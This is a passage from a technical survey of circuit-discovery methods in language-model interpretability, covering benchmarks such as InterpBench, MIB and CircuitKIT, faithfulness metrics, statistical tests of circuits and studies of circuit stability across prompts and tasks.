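Training that overwrites only one component outside the circuit at a time can leave backups in place, because two components that can replace each other will both look irrelevant. Gupta and colleagues trained 16 Tracr-based models this way and used them to compare search methods. For the 69 models they added later, they overwrote each outside component with a probability of 50%, so that several could be overwritten in the same run, to discourage backups.

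### How certain is the built-in circuit?

In the 16 main models, resampling a component outside the circuit almost never changed the answer. The largest effect was 9%, and most were zero. Components inside the circuit usually had large effects, often changing the answer every time. Mean ablation separated the two groups similarly, although training had not used it.

Zero ablation gave less reassuring results. Some components outside the circuit had large effects, and in one model the median effect was 75%. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be "entirely true", but note that zero ablation is widely considered unreliable. The large effects could come from outside components that output a constant, which strict training allows and zero ablation removes.

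Mean-ablating everything outside the circuit at once left accuracy at 100% in two models but reduced it to 63% in the worst classifier. In the model that calculates the share of x's so far, no answer stayed within 0.05 of the original, and 84% stayed within 0.25. The circuit in these models is therefore certain for the interventions used in training, but not necessarily faithful under every ablation.

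The strict models resemble ordinary trained networks more closely than compiled models do. In one layer of the model that counts x's, the weight distribution had a KL divergence of 0.16 from that of a normally trained network, compared with 6.87 for the Tracr version.

### ACDC first, EAP last

Gupta and colleagues ran five methods on the 16 models and measured each method's area under the ROC curve for edges. The table compares ACDC with each of the others. The middle column gives the chance that a random ACDC result has a larger area than a random result from the other method, so 50% means no advantage.

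| Compared with ACDC | ACDC has the larger area | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 91% | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 74% | 0.0004 |
| EAP-IG | 56% | 0.10 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 54% | 0.03 |

EAP clearly did much worse than the other methods. ACDC and EAP-IG were statistically indistinguishable. ACDC's lead over edge-level subnetwork probing was tiny, and a p-value of 0.03 is weak evidence when comparing ten pairs of methods.

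Syed and colleagues had found the opposite, with EAP ahead of ACDC on two of three tasks and on average. They judged both methods against circuits that researchers had found by hand, so EAP may have been better at finding what human researchers find. The two studies also used different networks. Gupta and colleagues found that their models had very small gradients, possibly because they had trained the models to perfect accuracy.

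Vanishing gradients hurt EAP when they affect some edges or prompts more than others, since shrinking every score equally leaves the ranking unchanged. The choice of metric may have contributed. For tasks with categories, Gupta and colleagues ran EAP with cross-entropy, whose gradient with respect to the right answer's logit is the answer's probability minus 1. A prompt on which the model gives the right answer a probability of 90% therefore has a gradient 100 times larger than one on which it gives 99.9%, and a few unusual prompts can dominate the average. The logit difference that Syed and colleagues used on IOI does not have this problem. EAP-IG also takes gradients at blended inputs, where the model's predictions are usually less certain, which would explain why it did well with the same loss.

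Later results support the view that EAP's failure depends on the setup. *MIB* includes another IOI model with a built-in circuit, on which EAP had an area of 0.73 and EAP-IG had 0.71.

Gupta and colleagues call *InterpBench* a worst-case analysis, arguing that a method that fails on such simple models will not find faithful circuits in large ones. EAP's result weakens this argument, since the way these models were trained can cause a method to fail. Each model also performs only one small task, so success on *InterpBench* does not guarantee success on a language model that performs thousands.

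### MIB: the same test for every method

Apart from that one model, *MIB* scores circuits by faithfulness in four language models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are:

- **IOI**, with the second mention of the repeated name changed to a third name in the corrupted prompt.
- **Arithmetic**, such as "What is the sum of 13 and 25?"
- **Multiple-choice questions** that contain their own answer, such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?"
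- **ARC**, a set of school science questions with an easy and a challenge part.

The circuit results cover 11 combinations of model and task, since not every model can do every task. All methods use the same pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. Researchers can download the training, validation and public test prompts, but must upload their circuits to get a score on a private test set. For IOI, the private prompts contain names and objects that do not appear in the public ones, so a circuit that works only for particular names should be less faithful on them.

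A method usually produces a ranking of edges, and the result depends on how many of them it keeps. *MIB* therefore evaluates circuits at nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the edges, along with the full model. At each size k it calculates faithfulness f with the same formula as Hanna and colleagues, so that 0 corresponds to the fully ablated model and 1 to the full model. It then computes two areas:

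CPR = ∫ f(k) dk,
CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk,

where k runs from 0 to 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, rewards a high score on the task, so higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, penalises any departure from the full model, so 0 is best.

Suppose we measure faithfulness for only three circuits, which contain none, half and all of the edges. Two methods might give these curves:

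| | No edges | Half | All edges | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Method B | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.35 |

The areas come from the trapezoidal rule, which multiplies the width of each interval by the average of its two endpoints. For method B,

CPR = 0.5 × (0 + 1.2)/2 + 0.5 × (1.2 + 1)/2 = 0.30 + 0.55 = 0.85,
CMD = 0.5 × (1 + 0.2)/2 + 0.5 × (0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35.

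Method B scores better on CPR because its half-size circuit outperforms the full model. The two methods score equally on CMD because both circuits are 0.2 away from 1. A researcher who wants to find the components that help the model answer correctly should use CPR, while one who wants to explain the model's behaviour, including whatever works against the right answer, should use CMD.

Both areas give the same weight to every percentage point of edges, so small circuits hardly count, while the interval from 50% to 100% gets half of the total weight. A method whose circuits have a faithfulness of 0 up to 2% of the edges and 1 from 5% onwards would have a CMD of about 0.03, which looks excellent, even though it found nothing at the sizes Hanna and colleagues were aiming for.

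### Which methods did best

The table gives CMD on the public test set for some of the combinations. The second column gives the area under the ROC curve (higher is better) for the model with a built-in IOI circuit.

| Method | Built-in circuit (area) | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen | ARC challenge, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
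| Patching each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| EAP, corrupted values | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| EAP, mean values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| EAP, fitted constants | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | – |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Attribution for neurons | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
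| UGS | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – |

*MIB* concludes that EAP-IG with blended inputs is the best method on average. The version that blends activations is competitive on CMD but takes longer to run. UGS, the mask-learning method from Li and Janson, also does well but needs too much memory for the two larger models.

Patching each edge separately measures that edge's true effect. In *MIB*, this method was the best on GPT-2 but one of the worst on Qwen. *MIB* used fewer prompts for it because it is slow, which may explain part of the difference. The method also ignores how the effects of edges combine.

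Selecting individual neurons worked less well than selecting edges. Even with integrated gradients, it reduced the CMD for IOI in GPT-2 only to 0.27. Choosing a neuron includes a share of all its component's outgoing edges, so connections that the task may not need count toward the edge limit. Neuron selection sometimes did better on CPR. For multiple-choice questions in Llama, it scored 1.87 with integrated gradients, compared with 1.05 for EAP-IG with blended inputs.

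The highest CPR was 3.20, for EAP-IG with blended inputs on IOI in Gemma. Averaged over circuit sizes, the preference for the right name was about three times as strong in these circuits as in the full model. A circuit that matched the model at every size would score 1, so the high score shows that the method is good at leaving out components that reduce the preference for the right answer.

### When the two kinds of scoring disagree

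The best ablation differed when the same methods were run on ordinary models and on a built-in circuit. In ordinary models, EAP did best with corrupted values. On IOI in GPT-2, it scored 0.03 with corrupted values and 0.29 with mean values, where lower is better. But *MIB* also uses corrupted values to test the circuits, which favors searches that use them. On the built-in circuit, where the correct answer does not depend on the test's ablation, mean values and fitted constants did slightly better than corrupted values.

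The reversal is even sharper for patching each edge, which had the lowest CMD on IOI in GPT-2 but did worse on the built-in circuit than choosing edges at random.

This comparison has only one built-in circuit, so it cannot settle which methods are best, but it can catch errors that a faithfulness curve misses. If a circuit gets the right answer by a different route from the full model, as the three-edge circuit that counts names probably does, it can still be perfectly faithful, but a built-in answer key would mark its edges as wrong. The key also reveals missing backups, provided that training has not left any unlabelled ones. *MIB* includes the model partly because nobody can compute completeness reliably without knowing the true circuit.

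Faithfulness curves can be computed for the models people want to understand, whereas the models with built-in circuits are small. EAP's poor result on *InterpBench* also suggests that the way these small models are trained can distort a ranking. A method that does well on both kinds of test is a safer choice than one that leads on only one, and EAP-IG comes closest. Good benchmark results still do not establish that a particular circuit in a language model is the true one.

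### The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, used *MIB* for a competition in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight methods for finding circuits, submitted by three teams.

Mondorf and colleagues combined existing methods in three ways. Their parallel ensemble averages the scores from EAP and both versions of EAP-IG. Their sequential ensemble uses EAP-IG scores as the starting values for Edge Pruning, much as HAP does with EAP scores. A hybrid averages the sequential ensemble's scores with the three sets used in the parallel ensemble. Averaging helps if the methods make different mistakes. If one method overrates an edge because of a steep local gradient, low scores from the others will move it down the ranking, while an edge that matters should score well on all of them.

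Nikankin and colleagues kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how they selected edges. They recalculated the scores on repeated random samples of the training prompts and removed edges whose sign was unstable. For example, if edges were ranked by absolute value on a single sample, one that scored 0.6 on the first sample and −0.5 on the next would outrank a steady 0.3 edge both times. Arad and colleagues suggest that removing such edges acts as regularisation, because it suppresses strong but inconsistent effects. Nikankin and colleagues also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for positive edges and replaced greedy selection with integer linear programming, an exact optimisation technique.

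Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from the input to the output instead of single edges.

The table compares the entries on IOI with the figures that *MIB* reports for its own methods on the private test set.

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen | CPR, GPT-2 | CPR, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching each edge (*MIB*) | 0.01 | 0.48 | 2.39 | 1.20 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs (*MIB*) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.89 | 1.73 |
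| EAP-IG, blended activations (*MIB*) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.84 | 1.61 |
| Parallel ensemble | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| Sequential ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.37 | 1.71 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
| Stable edges and new selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |
| Whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | 2.24 | 0.35 |

Arad and colleagues call the gains notable, but on these two combinations only CPR improves. The best CMD scores are equal to those of existing methods or slightly worse. Arad and colleagues' own comparison is a little more favourable to the entries on GPT-2, because its baseline figures match those for *MIB*'s public test set, while the entries ran on the private one.

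Elsewhere, the hybrid ensemble reached a CMD of 0.04 on multiple-choice questions in Qwen, but Nikankin and colleagues' method scored 0.45 on the same task in Llama, worse than *MIB*'s edge attribution methods, which all score below 0.2. The ensembles covered only three of the 11 combinations, and the organisers did not compare running times, so it is unclear whether averaging four methods is worth the extra computation.

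### CircuitKIT: several checks instead of one number

*CircuitKIT*, the software library that Seth and colleagues released in July 2026, reports six checks separately:

| Check | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Patching | faithfulness with the complement set to corrupted values |
| Ablation | faithfulness with the complement set to zeros or averages |
| Stability | overlap between circuits found from different samples of prompts |
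| Robustness | whether the patching score survives rewording or another kind of corruption |
| Baselines | whether the circuit beats random and large-weight circuits of the same size |
| Generalisation | how well the circuit works on a related task |

None of these tests completeness, since they never remove the same parts from both the circuit and the full model.

Seth and colleagues ran six algorithms on IOI in GPT-2 small. The last column gives the share of 15 heads from the hand-found circuit that appear among each algorithm's 15 highest-scoring components.

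| Algorithm | Patching | Ablation (zeros) | Hand-found heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 60% |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 60% |
| EAP-GP, which adapts the path of integration | 1.00 | 0.22 | 67% |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 13% |
| IBCircuit, a learned mask | 0.49 | 0.71 | 33% |
| CD-T, which splits activations into relevant and irrelevant parts | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0% |

The three EAP methods have indistinguishable scores when tested by patching in corrupted values, but their scores range from 0.22 to 0.88 when zeros are used instead. CD-T does well on both tests, yet none of its top 15 components is an attention head that Wang and colleagues found by hand. Twelve of the 15 are MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues left out of their circuit, so the lack of overlap does not show that CD-T is wrong. Seth and colleagues attribute ACDC's low scores to the fixed number of nodes in each circuit,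 which is a poor fit for a method that selects edges.

Some of the good scores are also less impressive than they look, because the circuits can be very large. In Llama-3.2-1B, the same setting keeps 371 of 528 components, or about 70%. Seth and colleagues report overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92 between circuits found from different samples in six models, but two random selections of 70% of the components would overlap by about 0.54. These stability checks use three samples, but most of the other experiments use a single random seed.

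The checks gave the most different results on a circuit for refusing harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. With the rest of the model set to corrupted values, the circuit recovered 85% of the gap between the model's responses to harmful and harmless requests. With the rest of the model set to zero, the circuit's faithfulness was −2.61, and the remaining network favoured complying with the harmful requests. Seth and colleagues report negative values because a score limited to between 0 and 1 would have recorded this reversal as a simple failure to refuse.

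## 2024–2026: how circuits hold up on new samples, new inputs and statistical tests

Benchmarks make methods comparable, but a faithfulness of 0.85 could be impressive or no better than what many other subgraphs achieve. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned the usual criteria into statistical tests with explicit pass marks and applied them to six circuits that other researchers had used as answer keys. Researchers later reran the circuit search on new prompts, new kinds of prompt or finer units, and often got a different circuit.

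### Three null hypotheses

A hypothesis test starts from a default claim, the null hypothesis, and rejects it if results at least as extreme as the observed ones would be rare when the claim is true. Shi and colleagues count a probability below 5% as rare. In each of their three main tests, the null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit, so a circuit passes when the test does not reject that hypothesis.

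| Test | Null hypothesis | Conclusion after a rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit scores higher than the full model on 40–60% of prompts | Circuit and model do not perform alike |
| Independence | Across prompts, the complement's score is unrelated to the full model's | The complement still carries information about the task |
| Minimality | Removing an edge changes the circuit's score more than removing a random extra edge does, over 90% of the time | The edge is unnecessary |

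The equivalence test uses only whether the circuit's logit difference is above or below the model's on each prompt, not by how much. A circuit that is 0.01 above the model on every prompt therefore fails, although it is almost perfectly faithful, while one that is 3 too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the rest passes.

For the independence test, Shi and colleagues measure how strongly the complement's score and the full model's score depend on each other across prompts. They then shuffle the pairs of scores many times to see how much dependence arises by chance. This can be stricter than requiring the complement to perform at chance level, because the circuit fails if the complement's logit difference averages zero but rises slightly whenever the full model's does. But a complement that gave the same high score on every prompt would count as independent.

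The minimality test needs a baseline for how much removing an unnecessary edge changes the score, but nobody knows in advance which edges are unnecessary. Shi and colleagues therefore add a random path from input to output to the circuit, remove one of the new edges, and record the change in score. They repeat this 10,000 times for IOI and Greater-Than and 1,000 times for the other circuits. If 90% of these removals change the score by less than 0.02, a circuit edge whose removal changes it by 0.01 looks unnecessary. Because testing many edges produces false alarms, they divide the 5% cut-off by the number of edges tested. Testing all 1,041 edges of the IOI reference circuit would lower the cut-off for each edge to about 0.005%.

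To test whether a node meets Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion, researchers must search for a set of other nodes whose removal makes that node's effect visible. Shi and colleagues avoid this search, and suggest that a comparison with random edges could also replace the arbitrary threshold in ACDC. Without the search, however, backups can look unnecessary. In the OR network from the ACDC example, removing either branch alone changes nothing, so the test would flag both.

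### Only the built-in circuits pass every test

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled, proportion | pass | pass | pass |
| Compiled, reversal | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

The induction and Docstring circuits come from small transformers, and the two that fail everything come from GPT-2 small.

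Passing a test with few prompts is weak evidence for a circuit, because such a test rarely rejects anything. A circuit that scores higher than the model on 16 of 20 prompts could still just pass the equivalence test, but at the same 80% rate on 200 prompts it would clearly fail. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real defect. Failing a test does not show how large the defect is, because a test with a large enough sample can detect even a trivial dependence between the complement and the model.

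To see how much the failures of minimality matter, Shi and colleagues removed edges from the circuits, starting with those that had the least effect. They could delete about half of the Greater-Than circuit and about a fifth of the IOI circuit with little loss of faithfulness. On IOI, faithfulness sometimes rose and sometimes fell as they removed edges, which they link to components such as the negative name movers. They could also remove a few edges from the Docstring circuit, even though it had passed the minimality test. Random edges in that model had almost no effect, so an edge needed only a tiny effect to count as necessary.

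Two easier tests compare the circuit with random circuits instead of with the ideal. For sufficiency, Shi and colleagues built 100 random circuits from random paths and checked whether the published circuit was more faithful than at least 90% of them. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges. The induction and Docstring circuits passed against random circuits with 30% of the edges. These results rule out luck, but a random circuit with 90% of the edges is easier to beat than its size suggests, because it loses about 100 of the IOI circuit's edges if every edge is equally likely to drop out.

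The other easy test, partial necessity, compares the damage from removing the published circuit with the damage from removing a random one of equal size. All four published circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model, but the Docstring circuit failed when they came from the whole model. With resample ablation, removing the IOI or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This is likely because resampling everything reproduces the model's ordinary output on the corrupted prompt, while a mixture of clean and corrupted signals can push the output further away. The effect disappeared with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it by.

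### What an average over prompts can hide

A circuit can do well on average and still fail badly on particular inputs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used adversarial circuit evaluation to look for the inputs on which a circuit and the full model differ most. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, they showed that the IOI circuit can fail systematically on some types of input, including benign ones. This fits the wide spread across prompts that Miller and colleagues had found for the same circuit.

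The choice of prompts also affects which circuit a search returns. Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied this for EAP-IG. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, they found that gradient-based scores vary greatly from input to input and that the resulting circuits are sensitive to the search settings.

When scores vary widely between prompts, a method that ranks edges can select different edges from one small sample to the next, even if the model and task stay the same. This can happen near the cut-off for inclusion, where many edges have similar scores. For example, if two edges have true average scores of 0.30 and 0.25, and each edge's score varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, a sample of 100 prompts puts them in the wrong order about 36% of the time, assuming independent errors. With 10,000 prompts, this almost never happens.

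### When the prompts contain more than one task

More prompts do not help if they call for different computations. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing tasks on purpose. The tasks were IOI, addition, entity binding and sequence completion. In entity binding, the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model has to name the object in one of the boxes. In sequence completion, the model continues a repeated list.

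For each pair of tasks A and B, they ran the search on prompts from A, from B, and from an equal mixture of the two. Each search used 600 prompts, except direct patching, which is much slower and used 200. They kept the top 5% of edges each time and tested each circuit on held-out prompts from both tasks. Each table cell gives the circuit's faithfulness on A, then on B. Llama is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

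| Method, model | A and B | Circuit from A | Circuit from B | Circuit from mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, GPT-2 small | IOI, sequence | 0.63, 0.24 | −0.47, 0.60 | 0.63, 0.63 |
| EAP-IG, Llama | addition, binding | 0.92, −0.17 | 0.12, 0.60 | 0.92, 0.70 |
| EAP-IG, Llama | binding, sequence | 0.60, 0.02 | −0.12, 0.74 | 0.79, 0.81 |
| EAP-IG, Qwen | binding, sequence | 0.80, 0.26 | −0.02, 0.62 | 1.25, 0.50 |
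| Direct patching, GPT-2 small | IOI, sequence | 0.82, 0.14 | −0.15, 0.56 | 0.84, 0.46 |
| EAP, Llama | addition, binding | 0.92, −0.13 | 0.02, 0.49 | 0.71, 0.08 |

In the first five rows, neither single-task circuit does well on the other task, but the mixed circuit is reasonably faithful on both. Its score does not show that it covers two tasks. In the last row, however, the mixed circuit works for addition but barely works for entity binding. EAP also showed no clear effect for entity binding and IOI in Llama, where the two single-task circuits already worked moderately well on each other's prompts.

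Averaging explains the usual result. If an edge scores 1 on every prompt from A and 0 on every prompt from B, its average over an equal mixture is 0.5, still far above the scores of the many edges that matter to neither task. The top 5% therefore includes edges from both mechanisms. In GPT-2 small, the mixed circuit reached 88% of the IOI circuit's faithfulness on IOI even when only 30% of the prompts were IOI, and matched the IOI circuit at 40%.

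Across all the mixtures, at least 88% of the edges in the mixed circuits also appeared in one or both of the single-task circuits. In the mixed circuit that EAP-IG found for addition and entity binding, 28% of the edges appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither.

A single task may contain a similar mixture that is harder to notice than addition mixed with entity binding. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of their four tasks, changing the wording, the difficulty or the kind of name but not the task itself. They then tested whether circuits found on one variant worked on another, for 136 combinations of model and variant pair.

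| Task | Works in both directions | Works in one direction | Works in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In entity binding on Qwen, for example, the circuit found on questions about the first of eight objects had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Rai and colleagues treat only the seven pairs in the last column as strong evidence of separate mechanisms, because a circuit that works in only one direction could contain the other variant's mechanism plus something extra.

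They counted a transfer as failed only if the circuit's faithfulness was lower than that of the target variant's own circuit by more than a noise level. They estimated this level by resampling the test prompts while keeping each circuit fixed, and the median was 5.6 percentage points. This estimate leaves out variation from the circuit search. If rerunning the search on new prompts from the same variant also changed the circuit's faithfulness, some of the 86 one-way results might be noise.

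Their remedy is to compute EAP-IG scores for each prompt separately, group prompts with similar scores, and then find one circuit per group. This separated the different tasks in every mixture they tried. On the seven pairs of variants that failed in both directions, the groups also largely separated the two variants, but the circuits clearly divided the prompts between them in only four pairs, compared with two for random groups. On the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping, so it can detect a large difference in mechanism but not yet a subtle one.

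### Different circuits for the same computation

A difference between two circuits could also be an artifact of the search. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this on a single copying task, changing only how common the words were. Each prompt contains five words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five again, after which the model should produce the sixth.

The study divided words into four bands by how often they occur in the model's training text, matched the bands for word length, and added a control set that followed natural frequencies. It ran ACDC on five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using three fresh samples from each of the five sets, which produced 75 circuits.

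Circuits differed in structure between word-frequency bands, and those for rarer words were larger. But edges that appeared in only one band's circuit also helped on the other bands. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Internal activations from one band also worked when inserted into runs on another. The study calls this mismatch between structure and function phantom specialization.

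Repeated searches within one band also gave different circuits that performed the same function. Some edges can replace each other, and tiny differences between prompts can change which ones ACDC selects. The study therefore recommends repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most of the resulting circuits.

This negative result needs evidence that the method could have found a real difference, so the study trained small transformers on an artificial task in which one cue means to copy from the prompt and another means to answer from memory. In six of these models, direct ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components, and the study's analysis detected the difference. In the Pythia models, the analysis could reliably detect a band-specific advantage of about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model. A smaller experiment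 on subject–verb agreement gave the same pattern. The study did not test whether the model handles rare words at different token positions or with different features inside the same components.

A circuit's score can depend heavily on whether the test keeps only the circuit's own edges. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of any component that sends at least one edge in the circuit. If a head has 100 outgoing edges and the circuit contains three, this source-level test keeps all 100. A source-level test raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. The extra edges can make circuits look more faithful than they are and make differences between them harder to see. On IOI, however, Miller and colleagues found that removing the extra edges raised the circuit's score.

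### Whole components and single neurons

The size of a circuit's parts also affects how stable it looks. Li and Subramani, who compared EAP-IG and RelP to show how much the choice of method changes a circuit, also measured how often parts recur across prompts and whether they matter more to their own task than to others. They tested five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks (IOI, addition, Boolean logic, multiple choice, and the easy and challenge parts of ARC), with 1,000 prompts per task.

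They first found a separate circuit for each prompt, made up of the highest-scoring 10% of components. The task's circuit consists of the components that appear in at least half of these circuits. Reuse is the share of a prompt's circuit that is also in the task's circuit, averaged over all prompts. For example, if a prompt's circuit has 20 components and 17 of them are in the task's circuit, that prompt's share is 85%.

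Specificity here is the drop in a task's accuracy when its own circuit is set to zero, minus the average drop in that same accuracy when each of the other five tasks' circuits is set to zero instead. A difference near zero means that the task's own circuit is no more important to it than the other circuits are on average.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
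|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, percentage points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits built from heads and MLP layers are therefore stable across prompts but barely specific to a task, while circuits built from individual MLP neurons are more task-specific but less stable. Neuron reuse is low but still reflects some structure. If each prompt selected a random 10% of the neurons, essentially no neuron would appear in half of the 1,000 circuits, so reuse would be zero.

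The components lack specificity largely because every task needs some of the same ones. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components (14 MLP layers and three attention heads). One of the heads attends mostly to the beginning-of-text token. Li and Subramani got similar results with mean ablation, so the pattern doesn't depend on setting these components to zero.

Even the components found in only one task's circuit were mostly not specific to that task. Addition was the exception, as removing its exclusive components reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. The neuron results also have an exception, as removing the neurons in the IOI circuit did not lower accuracy on IOI, even though those neurons recurred across IOI prompts. A part can therefore recur reliably without being necessary, perhaps because something else can take over its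 role.

In a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B, circuits built from sparse features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent, even though each feature should stand for something recognisable.

### Ranking components without corrupted prompts

Some instability comes from the corrupted prompts, since changing how they differ from the clean ones can change the circuit. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, propose a method that ranks components without them, called Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA). They reason that paraphrases of a prompt call for the same computation, so whatever their gradients have in common should reflect the task and not the wording. The method has three steps:

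1. Take 100 prompts with five paraphrases each. For every paraphrase, compute how the task's loss changes with each of the model's weights, and average these gradients over the five.
2. Group the weights by layer and type, which gives 24 blocks in GPT-2 small. In each block, use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95% of the total squared size of the gradients.
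3. Score each head or MLP weight matrix by multiplying two numbers. One is how closely the block's gradients agree in direction across prompts, and the other is the unit's share of the block's main directions, adjusted for its number of weights.

To measure agreement, the method scales every gradient to length 1, averages them, and takes the length of the average. The result is 1 if all the gradients point the same way, and 0.71 if half point one way and the other half point at right angles to it.

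On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, SCA ranked attention heads about as well as EAP and EAP-IG, and sometimes better. The test overwrites the highest-ranked heads with corrupted values and measures how quickly performance falls, so it still uses corrupted prompts. On IOI, SCA's top ten heads all belong to Wang and colleagues' circuit, as do EAP-IG's.

These results show that a useful ranking does not require corrupted prompts. They provide less evidence about stability, the reason for the method, because the main comparisons measure how good a ranking is, not whether a new set of prompts and paraphrases would produce nearly the same one. SCA scores heads and MLP matrices but not the edges between them, so it cannot determine which of several interchangeable connections belongs in a circuit. If the 100 prompts involve two mechanisms, the main directions will probably contain both.

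### Separating the causes of disagreement

When two searches return different circuits, rerunning them with more data and testing each circuit on the other search's prompts can help identify the cause. The table shows the pattern expected from each cause if it acted alone.

| Cause | With many more prompts | Each circuit on the other's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | the circuits become more alike | works about as well, once the samples are large |
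| Several tasks under one name | each kind of prompt keeps its own circuit | fails in at least one direction |
| Redundancy in the network | the circuits may stay different | works |
| Units that are too fine | overlap stays low, but rises when neurons are grouped into components | can work or fail |

The EAP-IG variance results concern the first row, and the experiments by Rai and colleagues concern the second. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* is mainly evidence for redundancy, where sampling noise determines which interchangeable edges survive. Li and Subramani's neuron results fit the last row but could also reflect noise, because each initial circuit comes from a single prompt.

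Rai and colleagues found that circuits often fail on other versions of a task, which seems to contradict the broad transfer reported in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The two papers conflict much less on similar tasks. The copying task closely resembles sequence completion, on which all nine of Rai and colleagues' pairs worked in both directions. The pairs that failed in both directions all came from IOI and entity binding, where a change of wording can alter what the model has to track, whereas a word's frequency does not change the steps needed to copy it. Franco and colleagues (2026), discussed in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, likewise found that different IOI templates lead to systematically different circuits.

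A second disagreement is over whether different tasks have different circuits. Li and Subramani found that removing another task's components did about as much damage to a task as removing its own. Yet in Rai and colleagues' experiments, a circuit for one task usually performed poorly on another. Both can be true, because Li and Subramani removed circuits, while Rai and colleagues ran them alone. Removing an MLP layer that every task needs will damage all of them, but keeping it does not supply the edges that a particular task also requires.

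Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that looked specific to IOI. Nine heads in the first three layers helped on all twelve tasks, but a set of six later units raised the logit difference only on IOI. Their test restores only the main directions within each unit instead of switching whole components on or off. Some of the specificity that Li and Subramani did not find in heads and MLP layers may therefore lie in directions within those components, although the two studies also used different models and tasks.

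The studies also give conflicting evidence about which search method is more reliable. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ACDC's circuits recovered 79–99% of the full model's accuracy in the models above 160 million parameters, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered only 2–15%. The paper attributes EAP-IG's low scores to the top-k rule, which can select edges that do not connect. Hanna and colleagues had replaced the rule for that reason. Rai and colleagues got far better results from EAP-IG, but they kept 5% of the edges and measured logit differences. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measured accuracy, and its ACDC circuit in the largest Pythia model had only 2.6% of the edges.

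## 2025–2026: whether a circuit that passes every test is the right one

Someone who presents a circuit may be making up to three claims about it:

- **Sufficiency:** the circuit alone can produce the behaviour.
- **Use:** the network relies on the circuit in normal runs.
- **Algorithm:** the parts of the circuit carry out the stated steps, such as finding the name that occurs twice and dropping it.

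Faithfulness is evidence only that a circuit is sufficient, and only for the prompts and ablation used in the experiment. For example, the three-edge IOI circuit usually gives the right name, but the network is unlikely to rely on it, since the circuit's only head is a negative name mover. Minimality tests also examine the circuit in isolation, so they can show that a part matters when the rest of the network is ablated, but not that the full model needs it.

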